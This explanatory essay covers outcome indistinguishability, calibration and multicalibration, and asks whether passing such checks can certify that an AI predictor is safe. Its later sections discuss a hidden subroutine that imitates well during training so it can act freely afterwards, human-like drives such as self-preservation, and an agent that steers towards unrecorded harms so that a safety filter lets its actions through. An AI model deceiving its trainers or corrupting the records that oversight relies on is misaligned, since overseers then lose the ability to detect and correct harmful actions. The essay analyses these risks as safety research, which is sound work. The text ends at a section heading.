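# Output Indistinguishability as a Safety Criterion for Learned Predictors, and What It Costs to Compute

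## Predictors, references and computational indistinguishability

Output indistinguishability is a standard for judging a learned predictor by its outputs alone. A predictor is any function that gives each input a probability for an outcome, such as a patient being alive in five years, or a distribution over several outcomes, such as the possible next words of a document. The predictor passes if no efficient procedure can tell outcomes generated from its probabilities apart from those of an ideal source, called the reference. Part of the standard's appeal is that nobody has to understand how the predictor works inside. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defined the idea formally. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, has since suggested it as a goal for formal results about supervising AI systems more capable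 than their supervisors.

If a program gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years, neither the patient's survival nor death shows that 70% was the right number. If the program used only age and tumour shape, a doctor could check the prediction by counting the survivors among patients who match on both. But modern predictors use so much information about each person, such as a whole genome, that no two patients match and there is no group to count. Dwork and colleagues therefore work with an abstraction they call Nature, in which each individual has a true probability and the outcome is drawn from it. The true probabilities may all be 0 or 1, in which case chance plays no part, but someone who has only the outcomes cannot find out whether that is so.

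### Calibration

The classical response is to judge forecasts in bulk. A predictor p is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it assigns the value v, the outcome occurs a fraction v of the time:

Pr[outcome = 1 | p(x) = v] = v, for every v that p outputs.

When forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), shows why this is useful with the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The loss is 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for going without it in the rain. Someone who faces a chance q of rain has an expected loss of 0.1(1 − q) with the umbrella and 0.9q without it, so carrying it is better when q is above 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can treat it as q, and their average loss will equal the expected loss calculated from the forecast.

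Calibration is a real but weak guarantee. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Two calibrated forecasters can also disagree about tomorrow, one at 60% and the other at 30%, because each number is an average over a different set of days. And a predictor can be calibrated over a whole population but badly wrong for patients with an uncommon medical history, because there are too few of them to affect the average much.

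Gopalan and Hu also restate calibration in terms of indistinguishability. They compare two pairs, each containing the forecast p(x) for a random input x. One pair also contains the real outcome, and the other contains the result of tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability p(x). The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the two pairs have the same distribution. This means that an observer who sees the forecast and the outcome, but not x, cannot tell real outcomes from the coin tosses. An observer who also sees x can apply far more demanding checks, and the amount of computation available to the observer then matters.

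### Two ways for distributions to be alike

Suppose X and Y are two random sources. The statistical distance between them, as Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, defines it, is

½ Σ |Pr[X = v] − Pr[Y = v]|,

with the sum running over all possible values v. The same number is the largest gap Pr[X ∈ S] − Pr[Y ∈ S] over all sets S of values. The best S consists of the values more probable under X, and an observer who accepts a sample when it falls in S does as well as anyone could. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are at distance 0.1, so no test of a single toss separates them by more than 0.1. When the distance is negligible the sources are statistically close, and no observer can tell them apart from one sample, whatever computer the observer owns.

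Goldreich imagines a game in which Bob must guess the result of Alice's coin toss while the coin is still in the air. The coin's motion already determines the result, yet Bob wins only half the time. Instruments that record the motion precisely don't help him if he can't process the readings before the coin lands. If they are connected to a computer that can solve the equations of motion in time, he may win more often. The coin is the same in each case, so on this view its randomness is relative to the information and computing power of whoever is guessing.

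Formalizing this requires a measure of effort, which here is usually circuit size. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary operations on bits, such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of operations in it. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length. Every yes-or-no function of n bits has a circuit that computes it, since a circuit can contain a table of all 2ⁿ answers, so what matters is how small the circuit can be. A circuit can also have useful facts wired into it, including facts that nobody knows how to find. A theorem that a small circuit exists is therefore weaker than a method for producing it.

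With this measure, the second kind of likeness takes one line. In the version that appears in the University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 7* (2023), X and Y are ε-indistinguishable by size-S circuits if every circuit D of size at most S satisfies

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| < ε.

The circuit D is a distinguisher, and the quantity on the left is its advantage. Statistical closeness requires this advantage to be small for every D, while computational indistinguishability requires it only for D of limited size.

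Whether a computation counts as limited depends on how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. Theorists call a computation efficient if that number is polynomial in n, such as n³, and regard exponential growth such as 2ⁿ as out of reach. At n = 100, a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a millisecond but would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. The convention is crude, since it counts an impractical n¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient, but it gives a stable theory. The gap between polynomial and exponential growth often separates checking an answer from finding one. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of satisfiability. Finding values that make a long logical formula true is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, while checking proposed values takes one pass through the formula.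 Much of the hope for efficient checks on powerful predictors rests on such gaps.

### A pseudorandom generator

The output of a pseudorandom generator and a truly random string of the same length are the standard example of sources that are statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string. Suppose it turns k random bits into 2k bits. There are only 2ᵏ seeds, so it can produce at most 2ᵏ of the 2²ᵏ possible strings. An observer with unlimited time can run the program on every seed and accept a string only if it matches one of the outputs. That observer accepts everything the generator produces but accepts a truly random string with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the statistical distance is nearly 1. This search takes 2ᵏ runs, however, and by definition every polynomial-time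 distinguisher has only negligible advantage against a pseudorandom generator.

Computational indistinguishability is a much stronger requirement than passing a battery of tests. Goldreich warns that many of the "random number generators" in common use have only passed some collection of statistical tests, which gives no assurance that they will pass the next test or suit the next application. The same caution applies to a predictor that has done well on benchmarks.

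Whether such generators exist is unproven. Goldreich presents the theorem that they exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute and, on typical outputs, infeasible to invert. A proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P differs from NP, a question still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on what a solution might do to encryption. Particular candidates can be broken before that question is settled. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses had been there from the start, though they do not affect the newer post-quantum standards or settle whether one-way functions exist.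 A claim that no efficient observer can tell two things apart usually depends on a hardness assumption, so it is worth checking which assumption it makes.

A worst-case statement covers every input of a given length, whereas an average-case statement covers inputs drawn from a stated distribution and may fail on a small share of them. The two can differ widely, as factoring shows. Half of all whole numbers are even, so finding a factor of a random number is often trivial. The numbers believed to be hard to factor are products of two large random primes. Cryptography needs hardness on average, because an encryption scheme that is hard to break for only a few rare keys is useless.

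The guarantee's average-case form is a weakness for predictors. If a predictor matches its reference except on inputs that occur 1% of the time, no distinguisher of any size can have an advantage above 0.01, even if every output on those inputs is disastrous.

### The choice of reference

A small advantage means that the predictor is close to some reference, but researchers use different references. Dwork and colleagues use nature, meaning the outcomes that actually occur. Cao and Vempala, who study language models, use the distribution that generated the training text. In work on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which systems argue before a human judge, the reference is the set of correct answers to the disputed questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims for a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by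 conditioning a prior on data. Computing exact posteriors takes exponential time in general, so UK AISI suggests settling for indistinguishability from them.

These choices can lead to very different predictions. Suppose that two drugs are dangerous in combination, but the few small trials on record happen to suggest otherwise. A predictor that matches nature assigns a high probability of harm to patients who take both. One that matches the training text reproduces what people have written about the drugs, including outdated leaflets and forum posts, in roughly the proportions found in that text. Matching the correct answers means answering that the combination is dangerous. A predictor that matches the posterior might assign only a 15% probability to the combination being dangerous and still match its reference exactly.

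Bengio and colleagues state that their safety argument holds relative to the posterior, not the truth, and that the posterior can be mistaken if the prior is bad or the data are too few. Knowing that a predictor is indistinguishable from the reference therefore gives no assurance until we also know what the reference is and how accurate it is on the questions that matter.

### Two halves that nobody can tell apart

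Even with nature as the reference, a predictor can pass every efficient distinguisher and still be wrong about every case. Dwork and colleagues give an example when they introduce their definition. Each input has a fixed outcome, which is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and no efficient procedure can guess which half a given input belongs to with probability noticeably above 1/2. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to every input then passes every efficient distinguisher, although the true probability is always 0 or 1.

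A distinguisher A receives an input together with an outcome, and accepts or rejects. In the real pairs the outcome is the true one. In the predictor's pairs it is a fair coin toss, which agrees with the true outcome half the time, and only the other half of the tosses can make any difference. Hence

advantage of A = ½ (Pr[A accepts x with its true outcome] − Pr[A accepts x with the false one]),

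where, if the difference is negative, one reverses A's verdicts. Any such A yields a way of guessing the halves. Given an input, run A on it twice, once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0. If A accepts exactly one of the two, guess that one; otherwise toss a coin. A little arithmetic shows that this guess is right with probability 1/2 plus the advantage of A, and it costs about twice as much to compute as A does. Since no efficient guesser noticeably beats 1/2, no efficient distinguisher has a noticeable advantage. The constant predictor passes them all.

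Halves of this kind are easy to construct if one-to-one, one-way functions exist. The input consists of f(x), where f is such a function and x is a random string, together with a random selection of positions in x. The outcome is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Whoever chose x can compute the outcome at once, but someone who has only the input cannot feasibly guess it noticeably better than a coin toss, by a theorem that Goldreich presents.

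The constant predictor is still wrong by 1/2 on every input. An observer with a full table of the true outcomes could accept a pair whenever its outcome agrees with the table. This observer would accept all of the real pairs and half of the predictor's, an advantage of 1/2. The predictor is also perfectly calibrated, which again shows how weak a requirement calibration is. Its mean squared error is 1/4, the same as if the outcomes really were coin tosses, so the error can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

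Still, 1/2 is the best output available to anyone under the same computational limits. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) proves a general form of this claim. Up to a technical condition on circuit sizes, the best efficient predictor of an outcome is the most random distribution that efficient observers cannot tell from the real one. Dwork and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual use of pseudorandomness, in which a simple deterministic program replaces true randomness. Here a simple random model replaces laws that may be deterministic and very complicated.

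The error starts to matter when the predictor's users face someone who can do more computation than the distinguishers could, or when they need to be right about a single case rather than over many cases. People who propose to trust an AI system based on its outputs may well be in both situations. Could a check on outputs alone certify how such a system will behave? How much computation would it take to build a predictor that passes the check, and to confirm that it passes?

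## Outcome indistinguishability and its four levels of access

Whether a predictor passes a check on its outputs depends on who does the checking and what they may see. Dwork and colleagues leave both open in their definition. Let x be a random input, such as a patient's file, and let y* be its real outcome, 0 or 1. Let ỹ be a simulated outcome for the same input, which is 1 with probability p(x). The predictor p is outcome indistinguishable, for a given class of distinguishers and a given ε, if every distinguisher A in the class satisfies

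|Pr[A(x, y*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

In words, no distinguisher in the class accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than simulated ones. The p after the semicolon stands for whatever access the distinguisher A has to the predictor.

Both sources draw their inputs from the same population, so a distinguisher can identify the source of a pair only from how well the outcome fits the patient. In comments on the paper by Dwork and colleagues, Goldreich describes the basic version as a restriction of ordinary computational indistinguishability to pairs that share their first part. The stronger versions go beyond the ordinary notion by giving the distinguisher extra information about one of the two sources.

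A predictor must make a distinguisher accept as often as real outcomes do, so a higher acceptance rate is not in itself better. By contrast, statisticians who study forecasting use tests that a good forecast should pass with high probability. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that estimates how often the outcome occurs in each of two groups, and is more likely to accept the closer the two rates are. If the groups really differ, a predictor that treats them alike fails because it raises the acceptance rate above the rate for real outcomes.

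### The medical board

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the access a distinguisher might have to the predictor by imagining a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or simulated from the program's predictions.

- With no access, the board sees only the file and the outcome.
- With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient.
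- With oracle access, it can run the program on any other file, including files of patients who don't exist.
- With code access, it can read the program itself.

Seeing the prediction can make it much easier for a board to tell simulated outcomes from real ones. Suppose every patient's true chance of survival is 1/2, and the program assigns each patient a 0 or a 1 in no recognisable pattern, with equal numbers of each. To a board with no access, both the simulated and the real outcomes look like coin tosses. A board with sample access can accept whenever the outcome equals the prediction. It then accepts all of the simulated outcomes but only half of the real ones, which is an advantage of 1/2.

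Queries add power when the outcomes of different patients are connected. Suppose the patients are pairs of identical twins with an inherited disease, twins always have the same outcome, and anyone can derive one twin's file from the other's. The program predicts the elder twin's outcome correctly, as 0 or 1, but gives 1/2 for the younger. When a board with oracle access receives a younger twin's file and an outcome, it can run the program on the elder twin's file and accept if the prediction matches the outcome. It accepts every real outcome and half of the simulated ones. A board with sample access sees only the prediction of 1/2 for the younger twin, and can't run this test unless it can predict the elder twin's outcome without the program.

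The board's advantage in this example depends on choosing its query after seeing the patient. Dwork and colleagues consider a board that may query the program for as long as it likes, but must give up its access and keep only a short summary before the patient's file arrives. They prove that such a board is no more powerful than a collection of sample-access boards, one for each possible summary, with the summary built in. Because adaptive queries give a board more power, they argue that auditors of risk scores should be able to query the program.

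A board with the code can run the program on any file, so code access includes everything oracle access offers. The board can also examine how the program makes its predictions. Reading a longer program takes more work, so at this level the distinguishers must be allowed to grow with the length of the predictor's description.

### Groups and distinguishers

The two lower levels match conditions from research on fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced both conditions to protect groups that a learning algorithm might neglect.

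Their example is a community whose members, on average, are unlikely to repay a loan. A lender's algorithm might distinguish between applicants outside the community but assign everyone in it the same low probability of repayment. If that probability equals the community's true repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, yet members who would repay still can't borrow.

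The remedy is to make demands about many groups at once, including groups inside other groups. Let C be a collection of groups. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction is right in every group S in C, up to an error α:

|E[y* | x ∈ S] − E[p(x) | x ∈ S]| ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated if it is also calibrated within every group, so that for each value v that it outputs

|E[y* | x ∈ S and p(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

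The formal definition exempts values that are very rare within a group, since a small sample couldn't check them.

The collection can't contain every group. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always point to people who did better than predicted, such as the borrowers who repaid, but they may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a limited computation could have picked out from the data beforehand. For example, a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree could define such a group. These groups can overlap and need not involve race, sex or any other protected attribute.

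A group becomes a distinguisher in one step. For a group S, let A_S accept when the input is in S and the outcome is 1. It accepts a real pair with probability Pr[x ∈ S] times the true rate in S, and a simulated pair with probability Pr[x ∈ S] times the average prediction in S. Hence

advantage of A_S = Pr[x ∈ S] × (error of the average prediction in S).

If every such distinguisher has a small enough advantage, the predictor is multiaccurate. The same error gives a smaller advantage in a smaller group. An error of 20 percentage points gives an advantage of 0.1 in a group that is half the population, but only 0.002 in a group that is 1% of it.

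The translation also works in reverse. Any distinguisher with no access to the predictor defines two groups: the inputs it accepts when the outcome is 1, and those it accepts when the outcome is 0. Its advantage is at most the sum of the predictor's errors on these two groups. Dwork and colleagues conclude that multiaccuracy to within ε/2 on all such groups guarantees no-access indistinguishability to within ε. Recognising the groups takes about as much computation as running the distinguishers, so neither condition is much more computationally demanding than the other.

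With sample access, a distinguisher also receives the prediction. Let A_{S,v} accept when the input is in S, the outcome is 1 and the prediction is v. Its advantage is the calibration error at v within S, multiplied by the share of the population that is in S and receives the prediction v. Sample-access indistinguishability therefore corresponds to multicalibration, though the same error bound requires a smaller ε than it does when the distinguisher can't see the prediction. Suppose the predictions take 10 possible values, the smallest group is 5% of the population, and we want calibration to within 0.1. The proof by Dwork and colleagues then requires an ε of 0.00005. Conversely, multicalibration to within ε/4 is enough for indistinguishability to within ε.

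### Two overlapping groups

Suppose a program predicts five-year survival for 1,000 patients using only their age. It gives patients over 65 a 40% chance of surviving and everyone else an 80% chance. The board is interested in two groups, patients over 65 and patients with diabetes, and 200 patients belong to both.

| Patients | Number | Prediction | Expected survivors | Actual survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
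| Over 65, diabetic | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 40 |
| Over 65, not diabetic | 300 | 0.4 | 120 | 160 |
| 65 or under, diabetic | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 120 |
| 65 or under, not diabetic | 300 | 0.8 | 240 | 280 |
| All over 65 | 500 | 0.4 | 200 | 200 |
| All diabetic | 400 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 240 | 160 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.4 or 0.8 | 600 | 600 |

The program is perfectly calibrated overall. Of the 500 patients with a prediction of 0.4, 200 survive, and of the 500 with a prediction of 0.8, 400 survive. Its predictions are also accurate for patients over 65. But its average prediction for diabetic patients is 0.6, and only 40% of them survive.

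The distinguisher A_diabetic, which accepts when the patient has diabetes and survives, detects this error. It accepts 16% of the real pairs and 24% of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.08, which is the group's share of the population (0.4) times the error (0.2). The program therefore fails if ε is 0.05, though it would pass this distinguisher if ε were 0.1. The corresponding distinguisher for patients over 65 accepts 20% of both kinds of pair and has no advantage.

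Ordinary calibration corresponds to observers who see the prediction and the outcome but not the patient. They can't detect the program's error, because that requires knowing which patients have diabetes. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) treats these observers as a special case of sample access.

A small change to the numbers shows the difference between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Suppose that 120 of the 200 older diabetic patients survive, as do 120 of the younger ones, and that 80 older and 280 younger patients without diabetes survive. The predictor is still calibrated overall, and its average prediction for diabetic patients is now correct, with 240 survivors expected and 240 observed, so A_diabetic no longer has any advantage. But diabetic patients have a 60% chance of survival whether their prediction is 0.4 or 0.8. A board with sample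 access can detect this by accepting only diabetic survivors whose prediction is 0.4, who make up 12% of the real pairs and 8% of the simulated ones. A board with no access could make the same check only if its class contained a distinguisher for diabetic patients over 65.

With the changed numbers, the program satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, an intermediate condition that requires overall calibration and correct averages in every group. This condition has become popular because it is often sufficient where researchers had used multicalibration, which is stronger. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) lists results in learning theory and complexity theory that researchers first derived from multicalibration and later from the weaker condition.

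### Accuracy and pseudorandomness

If a predictor's probabilities are close to nature's, it passes at every level, because no distinguisher's advantage can exceed the average gap between the two. But a lower prediction error doesn't always bring a predictor closer to passing. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows by proof that a predictor can do about as well as every rule in a benchmark class, on a broad family of loss functions, and still be wrong about the overall rate by 1/4.

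Making a predictor more accurate can cause it to fail a test it previously passed. In the hidden halves example from the previous section, the constant prediction of 1/2 passes. Suppose that someone who can compute the outcomes changes the prediction to 1 wherever the outcome is 1 and leaves the rest at 1/2. No prediction gets worse, and the mean squared error falls from 1/4 to 1/8. But the average prediction rises to 3/4, while the outcome is still 1 only half the time, so a distinguisher that ignores the input and accepts whenever the outcome is 1 has an advantage of 1/4 against the new predictor.

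The implication does hold in the other direction. Casacuberta and colleagues discuss distinguishers built from the loss functions and the benchmark rules. A predictor that passes all of these tests has a loss nearly as low as that of the best benchmark rule.

Requiring the predictor's probabilities, as well as its outcomes, to be indistinguishable from nature's would be too strong, as Dwork and colleagues show. Their distinguisher sees a real outcome y* and a probability q, which comes from either nature or the predictor, and accepts with probability 1 − |y* − q|. If nature is deterministic, its probabilities always match the outcomes, so the distinguisher always accepts them. It rejects the predictor's probabilities at a rate equal to their average error. To pass even this simple test, the predictor must therefore be nearly correct everywhere, which may be impossible. Nobody could run the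 test in practice anyway, because nature's probabilities are never visible.

Outcome indistinguishability is more closely related to pseudorandomness. At the no-access level, multiaccuracy is the same condition as computational indistinguishability in complexity theory, and Casacuberta and colleagues trace the first constructions of multiaccurate predictors to 2009 work in that field by Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan. However, a pseudorandom generator imitates uniformly random strings, which are completely understood, while a predictor imitates a source that may be arbitrarily complex and that its designer knows only through samples. The higher access levels add a further difference, since distinguishers can use the predictor's own answers to detect its errors, as the board did with the twins. An indistinguishable predictor can therefore need far more computation than the distinguishers it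 has to pass.

### Other outcomes and more samples

Five-year survival is a yes-or-no outcome, so one number describes its whole distribution. Describing the distribution of how many years a patient survives takes more than one number. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to such outcomes and finds that the right version depends on what the predictor reports. In the most demanding version, generative outcome indistinguishability, the predictor gives a complete distribution for each individual, which the distinguishers may inspect. Reporting only the mean and variance of a bell curve would take less work, but if real survival times are far from bell-shaped, an efficient distinguisher can tell the outcomes of any such predictor from real ones.

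Outcome indistinguishability also has versions for predictors that report only some statistics. The existential version requires that at least one full model with the reported statistics would pass every distinguisher. A weaker version, called oblivious, considers only distinguishers whose response to the outcome's distribution depends only on those statistics.

The equivalence with multicalibration carries over to the oblivious version, but only for statistics whose value for a group is the average of its members' values, which rules out variance. If one patient is certain to live two more years and another is certain to live ten, each has a variance of 0, while the variance of the two together is 16. Distinguishers can evaluate reported variances only if they also use the predicted means. Dwork and colleagues show that if distinguishers don't use the means, a predictor that reports a variance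 of 0 for everyone can pass even the existential version.

*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops the assumption that the data come from a fixed distribution. It gives an efficient method for data that arrive one item at a time, even if an adversary chooses them. The bound on the average gap between real and simulated outcomes shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds makes it ten times smaller. The paper's examples include predicting the next token in a text and forecasting each day's rainfall in all 50 US states.

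In the rainfall example, the guarantee covers only distinguishers whose access to the forecast is limited to its means and covariances. The method gets each state's average right, and also the tendency of neighbouring states to have rain on the same day, as far as these distinguishers can detect. But each day's forecast puts all of its probability on 51 patterns of rainfall. A distinguisher given the list of patterns could almost certainly tell the forecast from the real rainfall by checking whether the real rainfall matched an entry.

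All of these definitions can also allow a distinguisher to see several samples at once, which lets small advantages accumulate. In the original table, A_diabetic had an advantage of only 0.08. A board that collects 1,000 random files should count about 160 diabetic survivors if the outcomes are real and 240 if they are simulated, give or take about a dozen. If it judges the outcomes real when the count is below 200 and simulated otherwise, it will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

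Dwork and colleagues bound this effect for distinguishers with oracle access. They replace m real outcomes with simulated ones, one at a time. If a distinguisher can tell the all-real collection from the all-simulated one with advantage ε, each replacement accounts for ε/m of that advantage on average. A distinguisher with a single sample can reproduce such a replacement by placing its sample at a random position and generating the others itself. An advantage below ε/m on one sample therefore guarantees an advantage below ε on m samples. Anyone who sets ε needs to know how many cases the observers will eventually see.

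Dwork and Tankala (2026), in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, describe more exactly what efficient distinguishers can achieve with k samples. They replace each of the two sources with a stand-in that looks the same as the original to efficient distinguishers. The statistical distance between k samples from one stand-in and k from the other closely matches the best advantage an efficient distinguisher can achieve on the original sources.

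### Incorrect models that pass

Dwork and colleagues warn that their methods for producing indistinguishable predictors can also produce "an incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection". If the class of distinguishers contained A_S for every possible group S, only predictors close to nature would pass. But most groups have no short description, and recognising their members would take far too much computation, so a class of efficient distinguishers leaves them out.

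More access to the predictor doesn't remove the problem. On the hidden halves, the predictor that always gives 1/2 is wrong about every case. It still passes at all four levels, because querying it or reading its code reveals only that constant answer.

A predictor can also pass because the files lack relevant facts. Dwork and colleagues note that a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. With such files, even very powerful distinguishers may be unable to tell real outcomes from simulated ones, though a single new measurement could change that. Dwork and colleagues suggest adding the new data to the files and continuing to correct the predictor. Correcting each significant error that the new data exposes brings the predictor closer to nature, so only a limited number of additions can expose such errors.

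Code access is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the board reads the program and finds a line that makes predictions far too optimistic for one rare combination of symptoms. If the board rejects every file for that reason, it rejects real and simulated outcomes alike, and its advantage is zero. The flaw can give the board an advantage only on patients who have that combination, so the advantage can't exceed their share of the population.

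## From indistinguishable outputs to a claim about safety

The definition of outcome indistinguishability does not include harm. If the reference is a fraudster, a predictor that imitates the fraudster perfectly passes every distinguisher. An argument from indistinguishable outputs to safety needs five more premises.

1. The reference is safe: its outputs are rarely or never harmful.
2. Some distinguisher in the class recognises the harm.
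3. The inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the inputs in the comparison.
4. Epsilon is small beside the harm rate that people can tolerate.
5. The predictor's outputs do not change the world it predicts.

The conclusion is that the predictor's harm rate exceeds the reference's by at most ε. Suppose the outcomes are answers to a request x, with y* coming from the reference and ỹ from the predictor. Let H be a distinguisher that accepts exactly when an answer is harmful. Then

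Pr[ỹ is harmful] = Pr[H(x, ỹ) = 1] ≤ Pr[H(x, y*) = 1] + ε = Pr[y* is harmful] + ε.

The two equalities hold because H recognises the harm, and the inequality follows from the definition of outcome indistinguishability. The right-hand side is small when the reference is safe and ε is small. Given the premises about inputs and the world's reaction, the result extends from the comparison to real use.

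Suppose human experts give a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, and a system that imitates them answers 10 million requests a day. The experts would have given 1,000 harmful answers a day. The system could give up to 11,000 with an ε of 0.001, or up to 1,100 with an ε of 0.00001.

The criterion is stricter than safety requires in one respect. A predictor much less harmful than its reference would fail the criterion, because H would accept the predictor's outputs too rarely.

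### A predictor that filters actions

A predictor can also help by judging the actions an AI agent proposes. The predictor gives each action x a probability p(x) of causing harm, and a filter releases the action if p(x) is at most some threshold t and blocks it otherwise. The reference is now nature, and the outcome is 1 if the action would cause harm. Nature doesn't have to be safe here, since the filter's purpose is to stop harmful actions.

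Consider the distinguisher that accepts when p(x) is at most t and the outcome is 1. It has to see the prediction, so it needs sample access. Let s be the share of actions that the filter releases. In the simulated pairs, each released action causes harm with probability at most t, so the distinguisher accepts at most ts of all pairs. It can accept at most ε more of the real ones. Therefore

Pr[the action is released and harmful] ≤ ts + ε,

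and dividing by s gives

harm rate among released actions ≤ t + ε/s.

With a threshold of 0.001, the bound works out as follows.

| ε | Share released | Bound on the harm rate among released actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.012 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.101 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 0.002 |

In the first row, more than nine-tenths of the bound comes from ε, so a stricter threshold would barely improve it. A stricter threshold can even make the guarantee worse, because the same ε is then spread over a smaller share of released actions.

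The bound is also an average. If 1% of the released actions cause harm one time in ten and the rest never do, the overall rate is only 0.001. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a bound on each action instead. They imagine a committee in which one member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. Relying on the prediction of the member who expects the most harm is then always cautious enough.

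They multiply each theory's plausibility by the harm probability it gives, then take the harm probability from the theory with the largest product as the cautious estimate. Suppose three theories have plausibilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and give harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.2. The weighted average is about 0.02, but the cautious estimate is 0.2. If the true theory is among the candidates, then with enough independent data the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability. A filter that uses it will also block more harmless actions.

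### Human behaviour as a safe reference

A human is the best-known candidate for a safe reference when a system produces outputs itself. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human and easy to distinguish from one. They contrast imitation learners with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained for competence rather than likeness to people.

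Bengio and colleagues object that training on human text plausibly teaches a system human drives such as self-preservation, which could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. One reply is that a faithful imitation also copies human limitations, since superhuman behaviour would distinguish the system from a human. This reply works for a single output, but perhaps not for how people use the system. A company can run a million copies of an imitated person at high speed, and together they can do things no human could, even though each answer may look human. The historical record also lacks the decisive case, since nobody has ever had total control of humanity and either used it or given it up.

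The argument covers only extinction. People also lie, defraud and manipulate one another, and an accurate imitator does so about as often as they do. Even for extinction, the criterion permits a harm rate of up to ε, and one successful attempt would be enough to cause it.

Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments that imitators are dangerous. Most of these describe a subroutine inside the imitator that takes over its behaviour, so they bear on whether training would produce a good imitation, not on whether a good imitation would be safe. One argument, which they trace to David Krueger, is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn that instead, and the optimal way to achieve most things involves taking control. Cohen and Hutter answer that an imitator has to fit all its data, and no human has ever behaved optimally in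 that sense.

Another argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others, is that a subroutine with its own goal might imitate well during training in order to act freely afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer first that nothing in the training data would lead the subroutine to believe that it runs on a computer whose future it can affect. Their second answer is that the subroutine's only useful job during training is to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" could do that job equally well, so further training should gradually remove the subroutine. They put less weight on this second answer because it depends on the system's architecture.

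*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. It proposes instead asking a predictor what humans would produce under conditions that haven't occurred yet, which might yield work that no one alive could do. But such questions lie outside the data, where comparing the predictor with real humans gives no assurance.

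The most capable systems are not pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, describe all cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents. Developers start from a purely predictive base model and train it for reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the base model. The safety case for human imitation therefore applies to the base model, and the finished product needs a separate argument.

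### Recognising the harm

Some harms may be too hard for any efficient distinguisher to recognise. A program might contain a security flaw that would take experts months to find, or advice might cause harm years later. Suppose the best distinguisher in the class never flags a harmless output, but misses harmful outputs that make up a share m of the predictor's outputs. The predictor's harm rate can then exceed the reference's by up to ε + m, and the criterion puts no limit on m.

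The premise requires only that a distinguisher for the harm exist in the class. Nobody has to have written it or know which one it is. If a predictor passes every circuit of up to a million operations, and one of those circuits recognises a certain poison in a recipe, the guarantee covers that poison even if no human could spot it. Ordinary safety testing, by contrast, needs a working detector for each harm. Confirming that the predictor passes is still difficult, because it requires a search through the class.

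If H treats all harms alike, it has no advantage when a predictor replaces the reference's occasional rude answers with equally frequent instructions for making weapons. The class should therefore also contain a distinguisher for severe harms alone, which limits the predictor's probability of producing them to at most ε more than the reference's.

With a filter, the distinguisher only reads whether an action caused harm, so the problem moves to the records, which must be correct. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent might tamper with the recording process by steering towards unusual situations in which harm occurs but is not recorded. A predictor that matches such records perfectly will give these actions a low probability of harm, and the filter will let them through.

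### New inputs

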